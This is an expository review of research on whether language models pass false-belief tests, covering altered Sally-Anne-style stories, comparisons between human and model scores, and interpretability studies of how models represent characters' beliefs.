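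The other three stories keep the original's sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. This is hard to reconcile with a phone call in which Mark told John what he was about to do. It is compatible with the transparent containers, since John could see where the cat is without knowing how it got there, but the text doesn't say that he has looked. Ullman checked this with one version in which John looks carefully around the room and another in which the box is opaque but the cat's tail sticks out of it. The model still gave the wrong answer in both.

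Kosinski objected that eight failures on variants of two tasks do not show how often a model fails. He also suggested that a model might fail the transparent versions because it does not understand transparency, rather than because it cannot reason about beliefs. Two later studies are relevant to these objections.

### How often do the alterations cause failure?

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes to the rest of Kosinski's stories wherever they fit. The resulting set has 183 items, 110 about containers and 73 about moved objects. It includes Kosinski's original stories, as well as container stories in which the label is correct and the character's belief is true. The models chose from a list of answers after seeing one example in a similar format.

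The next table gives the percentage of belief questions that two models answered correctly on the moved-object stories.

| Version of the story | GPT-3-davinci-002 (2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief story | Lower than GPT-4 | 97.5 |
| Someone tells the character about the move | Lower than GPT-4 | 83.3 |
| Question about the person who moved the object | 93.8 | 68.8 |
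| Object is on the containers, not in them | 71.4 | 0 |
| Transparent containers | 66.7 | 0 |

GPT-4 did better than the older model on the original stories and worse on three of the four alterations. A model that was guessing would have got some of the transparent stories right. GPT-4 got none right, so it must have given the standard false-belief answer each time. Judging from the percentages, there were only about seven stories with the object on the containers, but the results all went the same way.

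Results on the container stories were similar. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did much worse than older models when the character could not read the label or had written it. Nearly all the recent models did well on the true-belief stories, but Shapira and colleagues point out that the correct contents are usually mentioned last in those stories. Across all the questions in the set, including those about where things really were, GPT-4 answered 75% correctly and davinci-003 79%.

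In another of their examples, Natalie puts a ring in box A and stays in the room while Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not witnessed the move. It had apparently filled in her absence from the room, a detail that such stories usually contain.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. People seldom write down the obvious, such as a character being right about the popcorn, so a model trained on their writing may predict a surprising ending. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that the character cannot read. This training could explain why newer models did worse on some alterations, but the study did not test that directly.

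### Is transparency the problem?

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested whether models fail because they do not know what "transparent" implies. They started with the transparent-container stories from Shapira and colleagues' set, on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had each scored only 18.8%. In one story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

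The researchers then spelled out one step of the reasoning at a time. If a model fails because it misses a particular step, supplying that step should help. They used 14 stories and asked each model about each version of each story 20 times. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22 | 20 |
| The container is see-through | 19 | 20 |
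| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19 | 20 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33 | 36 |
| She looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |
| She looks at the container and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27 |
| She looks at the container and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56 |

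Explaining transparency made no difference. Adding that Anna looked at the container helped, but both models still scored below chance. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the text stated that she recognised the contents. In the last two rows, neither an extra sentence nor a mention of some other mental activity produced the full effect.

Pi and colleagues conclude that the models missed the common-sense inference that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), reviewing the field in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. They treat the result as evidence that many of the errors come from a limited understanding of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs.

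The results only partly fit that reading. GPT-4 did no better when the text stated that anyone could see inside, the physical fact it supposedly lacked. It scored 90% when the text stated that Anna recognises the ice cream, which is a fact about her mind. Working out what a person knows from what is in front of her is a basic part of perspective-taking, so a model that needs to be told has missed part of what the test is meant to measure. The score is also weak evidence that GPT-4 could do the rest of the reasoning about beliefs, because the added statement nearly gives the answer away.

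### Reasoning models on newly written alterations

By 2025, Ullman's stories had been public for two years, so newer models might have learned the answers. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote a new story for each of his eight changes and published scores for seven of them in January 2026. They tested GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek R1 and xAI's Grok 3 mini. Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off entirely, so they tested it with and without reasoning.

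These models had little trouble with the standard tests. All of them got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok lost any on the second-order ones. On the Strange Stories, all got full marks for lies, pretence, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. GPT-5 also got full marks for sarcasm and double bluff, while the others lost a few points, mostly for defensible answers. For example, in one story a boy spills flour all over the kitchen, and his father comes in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but answered that the father had not yet noticed the flour. Switching off Claude's reasoning did not change its total on the Strange Stories.

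The altered stories were harder. Each had two questions worth one point each. An answer earned half a point if it came close or if the model corrected it when asked to explain.

| Change to the story | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box with a false label | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Road sign that the driver cannot read | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
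| A friend tells the character to ignore the label | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| The character wrote the false label | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Moved object, transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moved object, on the containers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moved object, with a phone call about the move | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 14 | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |

Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 questions with reasoning on and on four with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it failed only the four questions about a moved object in plain sight. The gap in total points is smaller because the version without reasoning earned half marks on some questions, in some cases for correcting itself. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes because the label would override his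 memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys, so it evidently already had what it needed to answer correctly.

De Haan and colleagues draw the same conclusion more generally, arguing that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach but does not give it a new way of thinking about minds. Seven stories are too few to establish this, and one unusual question can noticeably change a model's score. For example, DeepSeek R1 lost half a point on the friend's testimony, and its written reasoning alternated between treating "he is delighted to find it" as part of the story and as the statement it had to judge.

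### Objects in plain sight

Nearly every model failed on the same two changes on which GPT-4 had scored zero in 2023. In the new "on" story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude's summary of its reasoning lists these events correctly, but then calls the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. The summary never mentions that he might see the flower when he walks in.

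De Haan and colleagues suggest that this change is harder for models than it looks. People picture the room without effort and notice that the flower is in view, while a model has to derive this from the text in several steps. Unlike the flower stories, the story with the see-through shoe box states explicitly that you can see what is inside, which could explain why three of the four reasoning models got full marks on it.

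Claude's remark suggests a different explanation, that the model recognised the familiar plot and stopped checking the details. Both explanations could be true, because a model that has trouble working out what is visible may be more likely to rely on the familiar plot.

Vague wording in the stories may also cause some of the failures. In Ullman's "on" version, John looks around the room before the question, but the new version leaves this out and keeps the sentence about Adu not knowing what happened. A person who had just opened the door might first go to where he left the flower. In the transparent version, Lin moves the flower from a clear plastic bag to an aquarium, and the reader must assume the aquarium is glass. Adding that Adu looks around the room would show whether the models fail because the text is vague. If they still answered "the chest", as davinci-003 did with Ullman's version,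 vagueness could not be the reason.

### Does more reasoning help on larger sets?

A single odd item affects the results less in a larger set of stories. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for one such set, ParaphrasedToMi, which is modelled on the Sally-Anne test. The models are slightly older than those in de Haan and colleagues' own experiments. In some stories the character has a false belief about where the object is, and in others the character knows. The scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 questions of each kind. "Effort" in the table is a setting that controls how much an OpenAI reasoning model writes before it answers.

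| Model | False-belief questions (%) | True-belief questions (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |

De Haan and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning models generally have higher averages, but o3-mini's average was exactly the same at high reasoning effort as at low. At high effort, it answered almost every false-belief question correctly but got most of the true-belief questions wrong. More reasoning had made it more inclined to answer that the character did not know (an ignorance bias), without making it better at telling the two kinds of story apart. Some of the true-belief answers may be open to dispute, but that would not explain why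 o3-mini did so much better on them at low effort.

Reasoning does not always produce this bias. Alibaba's QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, showed the opposite bias, scoring 27.5% on false-belief questions and 90% on true-belief ones. More reasoning effort also raised o1's true-belief score by 12 points and barely lowered its false-belief score, as one would expect if it were following the stories more closely. Even so, o1 answered only about half of the true-belief questions correctly, while GPT-4o, which did no reasoning, answered four-fifths of them correctly.

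## Do people pass the altered stories?

People pass some of them. Ullman said his alterations should not matter to anyone with a theory of mind, but he did not test them on people. Strachan and colleagues did so in November 2023, and people passed two of Ullman's four altered versions of the moved-object story and failed the other two. The two that people failed are the same two that nearly every reasoning model failed in January 2026.

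### A test with 757 people

The idea came up while the battery was under review. According to Nature Human Behaviour's file, one reviewer complained that the team's new false-belief stories all had the same plot, and suggested another. In it, Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth while she goes to the bathroom. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out, but waits until Anna comes back before moving them to the front pocket. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. The reviewer guessed that the story would also fool developmental psychologists who had seen too many Sally-Anne tasks and were skimming.

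Strachan and colleagues then adapted three stories, about a cat, a carton of orange juice and a grandmother's biscuits. Each had a standard version and four altered ones, making 15 stories in total. Each person read only one story, so nobody could form a habit from answering similar ones. About 150 people answered each version. Each model answered every story 15 times in separate chats, giving 45 answers per version.

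The table compares these results with those of the four reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested on newly written stories.

| Change to the moved-object story | People, 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 | Reasoning models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | Failed | Failed | Failed, though GPT-5 earned half marks |
| Object on the containers, not in them | Failed | Failed | Failed |
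| Someone tells the character about the move | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Question about the person who moved the object | Passed | Not among the reported failures | No scores |

LLaMA2-70B also did badly in 2023, but consistently passed the question about the person who moved the object.

Strachan and colleagues write that people were "likely" to say that the character would look for the object where they had left it, so "failed" does not mean that everyone gave the wrong answer. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, accept that people do worse on the altered stories, but add that the models did significantly worse than people. They leave open whether to emphasise that both groups make mistakes or that people make fewer.

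All three stories in the experiment were about moved objects, so it doesn't show whether people would expect Sam to find chocolate in a transparent bag of popcorn labelled as chocolate. Some later papers suggest that the result covers more. Pi and colleagues, for example, cite it as showing that people do badly when a see-through container has a false label.

### Why might a reader choose the old location?

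In one of the transparent stories, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in a clear plastic box in the kitchen and goes to school. Mia moves it to a glass-fronted cabinet and goes to work. Lucy comes home and enters the kitchen, not knowing what happened there while she was out. Where will she look for the juice?

The expected answer is the cabinet, because Lucy can see the carton through the glass. But people usually look for things they have not yet seen. Lucy walks in expecting the juice to be in the box, so she may well look there first and then notice that it is empty. A reader who answers "the box" because they are thinking of that first moment has understood her belief correctly.

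The wording encourages this reading. The story never says that Lucy notices the cabinet. Like Ullman's versions, it also keeps the sentence about her not knowing what happened, which a reader can easily take to mean that she doesn't know where the juice is. The biscuit story adds that Grace always takes a biscuit from the same clear container when she visits her grandmother, so she might reach for it out of habit without looking anywhere else.

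It is harder to explain why people failed the version in which the juice moves from the top of the cupboard to the top of the fridge, because that story says that Lucy looks around the kitchen. But the sentence about her not knowing comes next, as if she had learned nothing from looking. The question then asks where she will look "when Lucy comes back home", which takes the reader back to before she looked around.

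Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue more generally that every sentence in a written story seems to be there for a reason, whereas a child watching a tester act out a scene with dolls can ignore whatever doesn't matter. In their example, a story about a transparent bag of popcorn mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is inside. This would be too obvious to mention in real life, so a reader may conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. The sentence about what Lucy doesn't know could mislead people in the same way.

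These are possible readings, not established ones. The researchers asked people only where the character would look, not why.

### When the belief changes, and what the character can see

Strachan and colleagues noticed that in the versions people passed, the character knows the new location before returning, either because Mia has texted Lucy or because the question is about Mia, who moved the juice herself. In the versions people failed, Lucy's belief is still wrong when she reaches the kitchen door and can change only once she is inside. The reader has to work out that it changes, whereas the text-message story states that Lucy believes Mia.

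The versions that people failed also require some physical reasoning, such as remembering that glass is transparent or that a carton on top of a fridge is in view. Strachan and colleagues therefore could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar plot or overlooked these physical facts. Hu, Sosa and Ullman call such extra requirements auxiliary task demands. They recommend that researchers list them for each test and add control questions to check whether a model can meet them.

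In this experiment, the late change of belief and the need for physical reasoning always occurred together, so either could have caused the failures. A story in which Mia tells Lucy about the move as Lucy walks in would separate them, because Lucy's belief would change after her return without her having to see anything. If people passed it, the late change alone could not explain the failures. The reviewer's ticket story is similar, since Anna is already back when Beth moves the tickets and nothing is transparent, but the reviewer gave only GPT-4's answer. The story also leaves out whether Anna was watching.

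### Children also fail when the character knows the truth

Children make a similar mistake on true-belief stories, in which the character watches the object being moved. Children under four usually pass these stories and fail false-belief ones. From about four, children start to pass false-belief stories but fail true-belief ones, answering that the character will look in the first location. Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy (2022), in *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems in the true belief task?*, find that children pass true-belief stories again at around age ten, while other accounts put this as early as eight.

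In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) tested two explanations for this failure with 165 children aged four to seven. In the basic story, a cat watches a flower being moved from one box to another, leaves, and comes back. The tester then asks where the cat will look first. Among children who had already passed a false-belief story, only 20% of answers were correct.

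One explanation is that children of this age do not yet reason about beliefs and instead use a simpler rule. They would reason that the returning cat cannot see the flower, so it doesn't know where the flower is and will go to the wrong place. This rule gives the right answer in a false-belief story even though it doesn't involve beliefs.

The other explanation is that the question confuses children because it is too easy. Everyone saw the flower move, and people rarely ask where someone will look unless that person might be mistaken. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True …* (Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the child therefore suspects a hidden difference in point of view.

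To test this, Schidelko and Rakoczy added a cow that had missed the move, and asked about both animals. The question made sense because one animal was mistaken and the other was not. Children answered both questions correctly more often than chance, even when the cat had left and come back, a case in which the simple rule predicts failure. Children who were right about one animal also tended to be right about the other. In an earlier study, announcing "a baby question" had been enough to improve children's answers.

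The failures also disappeared when the cat stayed in the room after the move, the tester pointed out that it had been watching, and the question left out the word "first". This result fits the simple-rule explanation, and the debate continues. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a 2026 reply to a critique by Fabricius, defends the view that four-year-olds do understand beliefs, but grants that the evidence before the 2025 experiment was mixed.

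An odd question could affect adults too. Someone asked where Lucy will look for a carton in plain view may suspect a catch and give the familiar false-belief answer. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because adults passed the version that asks where Mia will look for juice she moved herself, which is just as odd a question. The oddness may matter only when the story leaves doubt about what the character has noticed.

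The same experiment is worth running on models. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, got most true-belief questions wrong, as the children did. If adding an ignorant second character raised its score, the ignorance bias would look more like a response to an odd question than a failure to follow who saw what.

### Do models fail because they cannot picture the scene?

De Haan and colleagues think the reasoning models failed because these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the room. But people failed too, which counts against this explanation, since most people can picture a kitchen with a carton on the fridge. De Haan and colleagues compared the models with how they expected people to answer and did not measure human answers. People reading quickly for a small payment might not have bothered to picture the kitchen, but then they would have failed because they didn't try,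 not because they couldn't do it.

De Haan and colleagues also point to the Strange Story about the spilt flour. Claude and Grok missed the father's sarcasm there, though someone picturing the room would hardly think he had overlooked the mess. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, working from the same text, got full marks on the sarcasm stories, as did Claude with its reasoning switched off. If Claude needed a picture to answer, turning off its reasoning should not have helped.

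Most of the reasoning models passed the story about the see-through shoe box, but this is weaker evidence against the explanation, because a model could answer from the text without imagining anything. A better test would give the story and a drawing of Lucy's kitchen to people and to models that can process images. If a missing picture is the problem, the drawing should help the models much more than it helps people.

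Claude's summary of its reasoning about the flower story suggests that the wording matters. It includes the line "The key point here is that Adu doesn't know what happened", which repeats the sentence left over from the standard story. That sentence may have misled people as well. Such summaries are not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but researchers could test the sentence's effect by deleting it for both people and models.

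Even if the same sentence misled people and models, it may have misled them in different ways. The text-message story also contains that sentence, but people passed it while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. Both models gave the standard answer even though the text stated that Lucy believed Mia's message, which suggests that they relied on the familiar plot more than people did. In the transparent-box story, a person might have answered "the box" because they were imagining Lucy's first step into the kitchen, while GPT-4 might have given the same answer by completing a well-known story.

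### What should count as a right answer?

People passed the version in which someone tells the character about the move, so the GPT models' failure on it in 2023 is good evidence that they differed from people. The 2026 reasoning models passed that version, and the moved-object versions they still failed are the ones that people also failed. These failures are therefore much weaker evidence that the models lack an ability that people have.

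Researchers therefore need to give each altered story to people before they use its answer key to judge a model. They also need to measure the percentage of people who choose each answer, because people and a model can both fail a story and still answer it differently. GPT-4 got none of the transparent and "on" stories right when Shapira and colleagues tested it. If 40% of people chose the cabinet, they would fail as a group but still differ from a model that never chose it. The samples also need to be large. With about 50 people per story, as in this experiment, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

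People also make mistakes on standard stories. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 12 moved-object stories from a 2023 study by Trott and colleagues, in which people answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly. People scored close to 100% in the battery, so a model that scored 90% would be above people on the Trott stories and below them in the battery.

A strict answer key can still be useful for other purposes. Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that a developer whose product could cause emotional or physical harm may want it to handle any story, however complicated. In that case a model's failures matter even if people fail too, but the story still needs one defensible answer. The story about Lucy's juice would need at least one more sentence, saying that she sees the carton in the cabinet before she starts to look for it. Readers would then no longer have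 to infer that she sees it, which is the part of perspective-taking the alteration was meant to test.

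## What do models compute when they answer a false-belief question?

A person and a model can give the same answer about Lucy's juice for different reasons, so scores alone cannot show how either reached it. Researchers have tested whether the statistics of language are enough to explain people's answers, and so far they are not. They have also looked inside models and found that several open ones represent what a character believes separately from what is true, though at least part of the mechanism also handles problems unrelated to minds.

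### Do word statistics explain people's answers?

The probabilities that a language model gives to possible next words summarise patterns in a vast amount of text. Researchers use these probabilities to test whether word statistics explain people's answers to false-belief questions. In a story about a book that someone moves, the last sentence begins "John thinks the book is in the…", and people complete it. Researchers predict which location people will write from the probabilities the model gives to the old and new locations, then add to the prediction whether John saw the book being moved. If this addition improves the prediction, people are responding to what John knows in a way that the model's probabilities do not capture.

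Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, ran this test on a 2022 version of GPT-3 as part of EPITOME, a battery of six theory-of-mind tests. On 192 versions of the 12 moved-object stories, GPT-3 was right 74% of the time and people were right 83% of the time. GPT-3's probabilities shifted with what the character knew, but controlling for those probabilities barely weakened the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers (χ² fell from 31.7 to 30.4).

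Three other tests in the battery gave the same result. One of them resembles the hinting task. A character remarks that it is cold, which could be a request to turn on the heater, but the heater is broken. People were less likely to interpret the remark as a request if the speaker knew the heater was broken. GPT-3 interpreted every remark as a request, whether or not the speaker knew.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the moved-object test on 41 open models with up to about 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Neither the amount of training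 text nor further training to follow instructions made a significant difference. For all 41 models, predictions of people's answers based on the model's output improved when they also took into account whether the character had seen the move.

Word statistics can explain a smaller effect in the same data. People were more likely to choose the old location when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the…" than when it began "John looks for the book in the…". The word "thinks" often suggests that the thought is wrong, and a model can learn this from text. The models showed the same bias, and the size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. But the effect of what John had seen was larger in people than in any of the models.

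The human figures exclude 513 of the 1,156 people who took the test, because they failed a question about where the object really was at the start or the end. The researchers did not apply this check to the models. The sample of models also included none of the large commercial ones, and the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested got full marks on first-order Sally-Anne stories. So the eight-point gap between people and the best model in the sample is not a limit on how well language models can do.

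The results rule out the claim that the word probabilities of these 41 models account for how people answer. They leave open how the models arrive at their own answers, because a model that had learned to track beliefs to help it predict words would also express that ability as word probabilities.

### Reading a belief out of a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that every layer updates. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

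A linear probe tests whether an activation contains a particular piece of information. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers adjust the weights on one set of stories until the total predicts the right label, then test the probe on new stories. They keep the formula this simple to limit how much the probe itself can compute.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on Mistral-7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version ends with a statement that the pitcher contains either oat milk or almond milk. If Noor missed the swap, the oat milk statement is true from her point of view but false in reality.

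The researchers trained separate probes for the two points of view. The probes could predict whether the statement was true from many attention heads. They could not predict whether Noor would think it true from most heads, but they could from a group in the middle layers, with more than 80% accuracy. A probe could not have done this by detecting a single phrase such as "does not see", because the right label depends on both what Noor saw and which milk the statement names. The result is therefore evidence that the model represents more than the true state of affairs.

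Yet Mistral answered just 33% of the false-belief questions correctly, so it mostly failed to use the information it contained. The general weakness of probes, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out, is that they show what information is present but not whether it contributes to the answer.

Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the activations while the model was answering. Pushing them in the direction that the probe associated with "true for Noor, false in reality" had a large effect, while pushing them in a random direction did almost nothing. The table shows the percentage of right answers for Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The last column counts only stories where the model got both versions right.

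| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, pushed | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, pushed | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Mistral became much better at telling the two versions of a story apart. DeepSeek improved on one kind of story but got worse on the other, and the share of stories where it got both versions right barely changed. The intervention seems mainly to have given DeepSeek an ignorance bias.

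### Swapping activations between two runs

A more precise method, activation patching, takes the new activation from another story instead of from a probe. Suppose that Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and the owner then drives it to Juniper Lane. In story A, Alice misses the move and should look on Elm Avenue. In story B, she sees it and should look on Juniper Lane. The experiment has four steps:

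1. Run the model on story A and save its activations.
2. Run it on story B and record the scores it gives to the two streets as the next word.
3. Run story B again, but replace one activation with the saved one from story A, and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Compare the scores. If Juniper Lane led by five points before the swap and leads by two afterwards, the swap has moved the answer three points towards Elm Avenue.

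Researchers repeat this for each layer or attention head, over many pairs of stories. A large change shows that the replaced activation helps determine the answer, but not what the activation contained, which could have been "Alice missed the move" or simply "Elm Avenue". *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) also warns that the results depend on the researchers' choice of texts and measure, and are evidence of a contribution to the answer, not a full account of how the model works.

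In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) copied activations from one story to another to find out what the activations contained. In each story, two characters in a restaurant each fill a container with a different drink. In one story, the right answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned. In the other, it was tea, the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied a late-layer activation from the tea story into the coffee story, the answer became "tea", so the activation held the word itself. When they copied a middle-layer activation, the answer became "beer", which was the first drink mentioned in the coffee story but not the right answer to either story. The activation must have held something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story.

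Prakash and colleagues describe a mechanism they call a lookback. The model labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance, links the labels, and uses them to find the answer once it reaches the question. If the text states that one character can see another, a further signal lets the model update the first character's beliefs with the second character's actions. This mechanism is hard to reconcile with the view that these models only complete a familiar phrase. The main results come from Llama-3-70B, and the team also studied Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. However, they analysed only stories that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism doesn't explain its mistakes.

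### A signal that also serves photographs and code

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, November 2026) tested whether this machinery is specific to beliefs, mainly on Qwen2.5-14B. The study compared belief stories with two tasks that involve no minds. One was Zaitchik's false-photograph task, here with a picture of the food truck taken before it moved. The other used a few lines of Python code. One instruction makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes. Another gives the list a second name, so the values under that name change too. In all three tasks, the model has to work out whether something still matches the current state of the world.

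The researchers paired stories that had the same right answer for different reasons, to separate the mismatch between belief and reality from the answer itself. In one, Alice doesn't see the truck move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, so she will look for it on Elm Avenue. In the other, she sees it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she will look there too. If an attention head signals only that her belief is out of date, copying its output from the first story into the second should shift the model's answer to Juniper Lane, which is wrong in both stories.

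Some heads had this effect, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. A largely different set, in layers 36 to 46, affected which location the model named. When a pair of stories differed in both respects, adding the two sets of effects predicted the result almost perfectly (r = 0.98 across 1,920 heads). The same was true in Gemma-2-27B.

The heads that detected a mismatch were much the same in all three tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.87 with that for code. The researchers then measured how these heads' activity differed between matching and mismatching cases in one task, and added that difference to the activations in another. The table shows how far this moved the answer, as a percentage of the effect when the difference was measured and added in the same task.

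| Source of the signal | Effect on belief stories | Effect on photograph stories | Effect on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 68 | 36 |
| Photographs | 111 | 100 | 39 |
| Code | 75 | 23 | 100 |

A signal taken from the photograph task shifted answers about Alice's beliefs slightly more than a signal taken from the belief task did. Transfer in the other directions was weaker, so the three tasks share only part of their computation.

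The mismatch signal also appears when the model processes code with a Python list, so it is not specific to minds, and the model is unlikely to be only replaying memorised Sally-Anne plots. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out other circuits that deal only with beliefs, and they used only three story templates and one code template. They also haven't tested these heads on stories with more complicated events, so their results can't explain why models fail when details change.

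People may answer false-belief questions differently from models. Brain-imaging studies have repeatedly found that the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though some researchers dispute what this means. Whether a model has a general mechanism is a separate question from whether such a mechanism can amount to theory of mind.

*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identifies small sets of parameters that affect a model's theory-of-mind scores. Changing them also affects how well the model understands language in general, which gives some independent support to the idea that the two abilities rely on shared mechanisms.

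### Where belief and reality separate

Suppose a model is told that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. It should answer "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is, and "red" when asked what color it is. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) looks for where models separate belief from reality, using versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

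The researchers first searched for a "slot", their term for the smallest part of an activation that controls the colour in the answer. Copying the slot from a story about a red cup into a story about a blue one changes the answer to "red". A slot found by asking about beliefs controlled answers about reality almost as well, with 87% to 95% of the effect, although the researchers had expected that it might control only answers about beliefs. The slot therefore holds a colour without marking whether it is believed or real.

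The separation happened later, at the end of the question. The researchers took part of the activation there from a text about someone's belief, with a different object and colour, and copied it into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The answer changed every time to the colour that Anna believed her cup to be, not the colour in the other text, which suggests that the copied part did not contain a colour. The researchers call this part a router because it selects which value the model reads out. A second router does the same for reality, and neither worked well in place of the other.

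Such experiments can find a place where an intervention works even though the model doesn't normally use it. To check whether the model normally uses the routers, the researchers removed them from runs with nothing copied in from another text. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions. Removing other parts of the same size made almost no difference.

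The study also shows how badly a probe can mislead. In one Qwen model, a probe on the colour word distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly, even though the slot at that word didn't separate the two at all. From the probe result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the separation takes place there.

The cup story states what Anna believes. In other stories, the model had to infer a belief from what a character had seen. For example, Carol watches Anna paint a cup blue but misses Ben painting it red. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, adding similar information about what a character saw almost never changed the answer. The models stored both kinds of belief in largely the same slot. The order of events varied, so the models could not have succeeded just by naming the last colour mentioned.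 Models with three billion parameters often answered that way.

Sahin's and Steele's teams both found a signal that directs the model to one stored value instead of another, but the signals may differ. Sahin's team compared characters who had seen a change with characters who had not, while Steele's team compared questions about belief with questions about reality. Testing the mismatch heads on the cup stories would show whether the two signals overlap.

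### What goes wrong with beliefs about beliefs

Most of this work concerns answers that models get right. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also examines wrong answers, using questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, that one event settles the question despite its four layers. In the paper's questions, every layer depends on a different event.

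Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 20% on the four-layer questions without reasoning and about 60% with it. Twenty people, who couldn't reread the stories, got about 7% right. The team also checked the statements that Street and colleagues had used to compare GPT-4 with adults. No statement above the second of the five published levels needed a separate event for each layer, so GPT-4's high scores at those levels are weak evidence that it could follow so many layers.

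The researchers tested which evidence two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, relied on. They blocked a model's attention to one paragraph at a time and measured how far the probability of its answer fell. When an answer was correct, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question typically made that answer millions of times less likely in Gemma and more than 100,000 times less likely in Qwen3. Blocking a paragraph that settled only a shorter version of the question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks, had little effect.

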